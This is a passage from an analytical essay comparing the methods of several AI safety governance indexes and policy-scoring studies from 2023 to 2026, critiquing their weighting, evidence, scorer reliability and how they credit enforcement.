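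The zeros also did little to lower the leaders' overall scores. If the six pillars count equally, a country could score 83 without any preparation for existential risk. The United States scored 76.0, even though the index reported that planning for this danger was lacking everywhere. FLI's company Index has the same problem because it averages domain grades, but it does publish a separate grade for existential safety.

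The pillar on laws has a different weakness. The paper acknowledges that most of the laws it counted concern cybersecurity and information security. It credited the United States with a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats and Saudi Arabia with its law against cybercrime. It gave France and the Netherlands no credit for any law, although the EU AI Act had been in force since August 2024. These results would have misled readers about which countries had laws on AI safety.

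There are also smaller inconsistencies that a careful outside reviewer would probably have caught. The text lists New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore. Google DeepMind counts as British for the existential safety pillar, but the UK gets no credit for the safety commitments Google signed at the Seoul summit.

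Counting incidents can even penalize openness. A country scores lower if the OECD's monitor, which relies on news reports, records more AI incidents there, so countries with many AI users and a free press will tend to look worse. If a government made companies publish more of their failures, its score could fall.

Yi Zeng, who led the project, joined FLI's review panel later in 2025, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names him among the leaders of China's own AI safety institute. Chinese public bodies also funded the 2025 index. These ties don't seem to have given China an obvious advantage, since it finished behind the United States and the UK. Still, the researchers were rating the state that funded their work, with no independent panel to check their judgement.

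### What the Beijing group changed in 2026

Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge have since co-led a much more careful assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no factual questions about each country, then used fixed rules to place it in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) to D.

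The new rules fix some of the worst problems of the 2025 index. General cybersecurity laws no longer count, and EU law now counts for France, Germany and Italy. Passing a law no longer counts as putting it into practice. To reach the top tier for laws, a country needs binding obligations on general-purpose or similar models, and a regulator must have penalised, banned or otherwise ruled on a specific AI product. Good scores elsewhere can't make up for an unmet condition, which is an advantage over averaging.

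The results suggest that governments are better at writing standards than at stopping dangerous systems. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for setting standards. Only six did so for incident reporting and five for controlling deployment, an indicator that includes powers to suspend or withdraw a system. Seven reached those tiers for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

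The second-highest tier for laws is fairly easy to reach. A country could qualify with a labelling rule for deepfakes and a privacy investigation into one chatbot, neither of which would help against a biological attack. The 130 questions cover emergency plans that include AI, but none is specifically about losing control of an AI system. They also leave out military use.

The World Internet Conference gives no overall scores or rankings and says its results are not a judgement of any country's capacity to govern AI. This may have helped it recruit contributors from several countries and from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. Its method is better than that of the 2025 index, but it probably puts less pressure on governments, which have little reason to fear an assessment that disclaims any judgement of them.

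### One researcher and 609 scores

Covi Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored documents instead of countries. It rated 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, Anthropic's safety framework and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, against 29 types of risk. An instrument got 0 for a risk it did not address, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties or other enforcement.

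The average of the 609 scores was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the results were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3. Alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67.

Governments may cover most risks despite the low average, because no single document has to cover everything. Suppose a country has ten laws, each of which deals perfectly with a different one of ten risks and ignores the rest. Every risk would have a law that deserved a 3, but the average across all the laws and risks would be only 0.3. It would make more sense to rate governments on how well all the rules that apply in one place cover each risk.

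Franklin's strongest claim is that voluntary company policies cover the most dangerous risks better than binding law does. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each scored 2.3 for alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. But Franklin also wrote that no company policy got a 3 for any risk. The two statements can't both be true, because 2.3 is an average of whole-number scores and would require at least one 3. Capping the companies at 2.0 would leave them ahead of the EU, so the claim may still hold. However, the mistake concerns enforcement, which is the post's main point, and a second scorer would have had a good chance of catching it.

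Some of the 29 items listed as risks, such as "deceptive alignment monitoring" and "macroprudential AI regulation", are things a government might do about a risk. A law that dealt with the same danger in another way could therefore get a 0.

One person's scoring can support broad conclusions but not fine distinctions. If a second scorer had given one more point in a quarter of the 609 cases, the average would have risen to 0.89, still below the score for a mention. The finding that enforcement is rare would probably hold too. But security and conflict scored just 0.06 higher than long-term and existential risks. Changing five scores in either category by one point would remove that gap, since each category contains about 76 scores on average.

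Using more scorers helps only if someone checks whether they agree. Researchers at MIT and at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they then used one of the models to classify more than 950 documents. "Governance failure" came out as one of the most covered risks. But in a note to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the researchers warn against using that result, because the model did not understand the category well enough. Six documents were too few to make the method reliable for every kind of risk.

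Their work supports part of what Franklin found. Both projects found little coverage of economic harm and gaps on AI systems that act autonomously or interact with each other. Because the projects used such different methods, their agreement on these points is better evidence than either project's average.

Franklin also published a reason and an excerpt for each score, which FLI doesn't do. A government that disagreed with a 1 could point to the passage Franklin had missed. Companies graded in the Index can read the evidence, but they can't see how any reviewer turned it into a grade.

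### How the methods compare with the Index

| | FLI's 2023 scorecard | Global Index for AI Safety | Franklin's study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object scored | Proposals | Countries | Documents | Companies |
| Scorer | FLI | The authors | One researcher | Outside panel |
| Published evidence | Links to proposals | Data sources and lists of laws | Excerpts and reasons | Grading sheets and some comments |
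| Credit for enforcement | If the proposal is binding | None apparent | If the text provides for it | Depends on the reviewer |
| Catastrophic risk | No separate column | One pillar of six | Some of the 29 risks | One domain, and much of two others |

The Index's main strength is expert judgement. Its reviewers can notice when a policy looks good but gives nobody the authority to act, which a count of laws would miss. The World Internet Conference's tiers are more consistent than expert grades, but they don't account for anything important that the rule-writers left out. A rating of governments could use fixed rules for factual questions, such as whether a power exists, and leave experts to judge whether the state could use it well.

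Scoring documents works worst for enforcement. Franklin acknowledged that a score of 3 reflects what a policy is intended to do rather than whether it works. The post appeared in April 2026, almost four months before the AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

Another approach is to give a law more points as it moves towards enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives a pending AI law 4 points out of 10, an adopted one 6, a partly enforced one 8 and a fully enforced one 10. The scale is sensible, but the paper averages it with up to six other measures, including a corruption index. Moving from an adopted law to full enforcement would therefore raise a country's score in that area by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. A government could gain almost as much by improving on several measures unrelated to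 dangerous AI.

These projects give surprisingly little attention to catastrophic risk, given who ran them. FLI wrote in 2023 that it had found a clear split between proposals that consider the risks of AGI and those that don't, yet none of its twelve columns covers this. Franklin's overall average counts each of the 29 risks equally, so a gap on lost jobs matters as much as a gap on loss of control. Equal weighting is reasonable in a survey of all AI policy, but an index of catastrophic risk would have to leave out most of those risks or give them much less weight.

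The suspension of Fable 5 is a good test of all these methods. A score based only on AI laws would miss it, and the 2025 Global Index for AI Safety had no indicator for such a decision. The World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment includes a question about whether a state has actually suspended or restricted an AI system, so the American order could count. An expert would still have to judge separately whether the decision was a good one.
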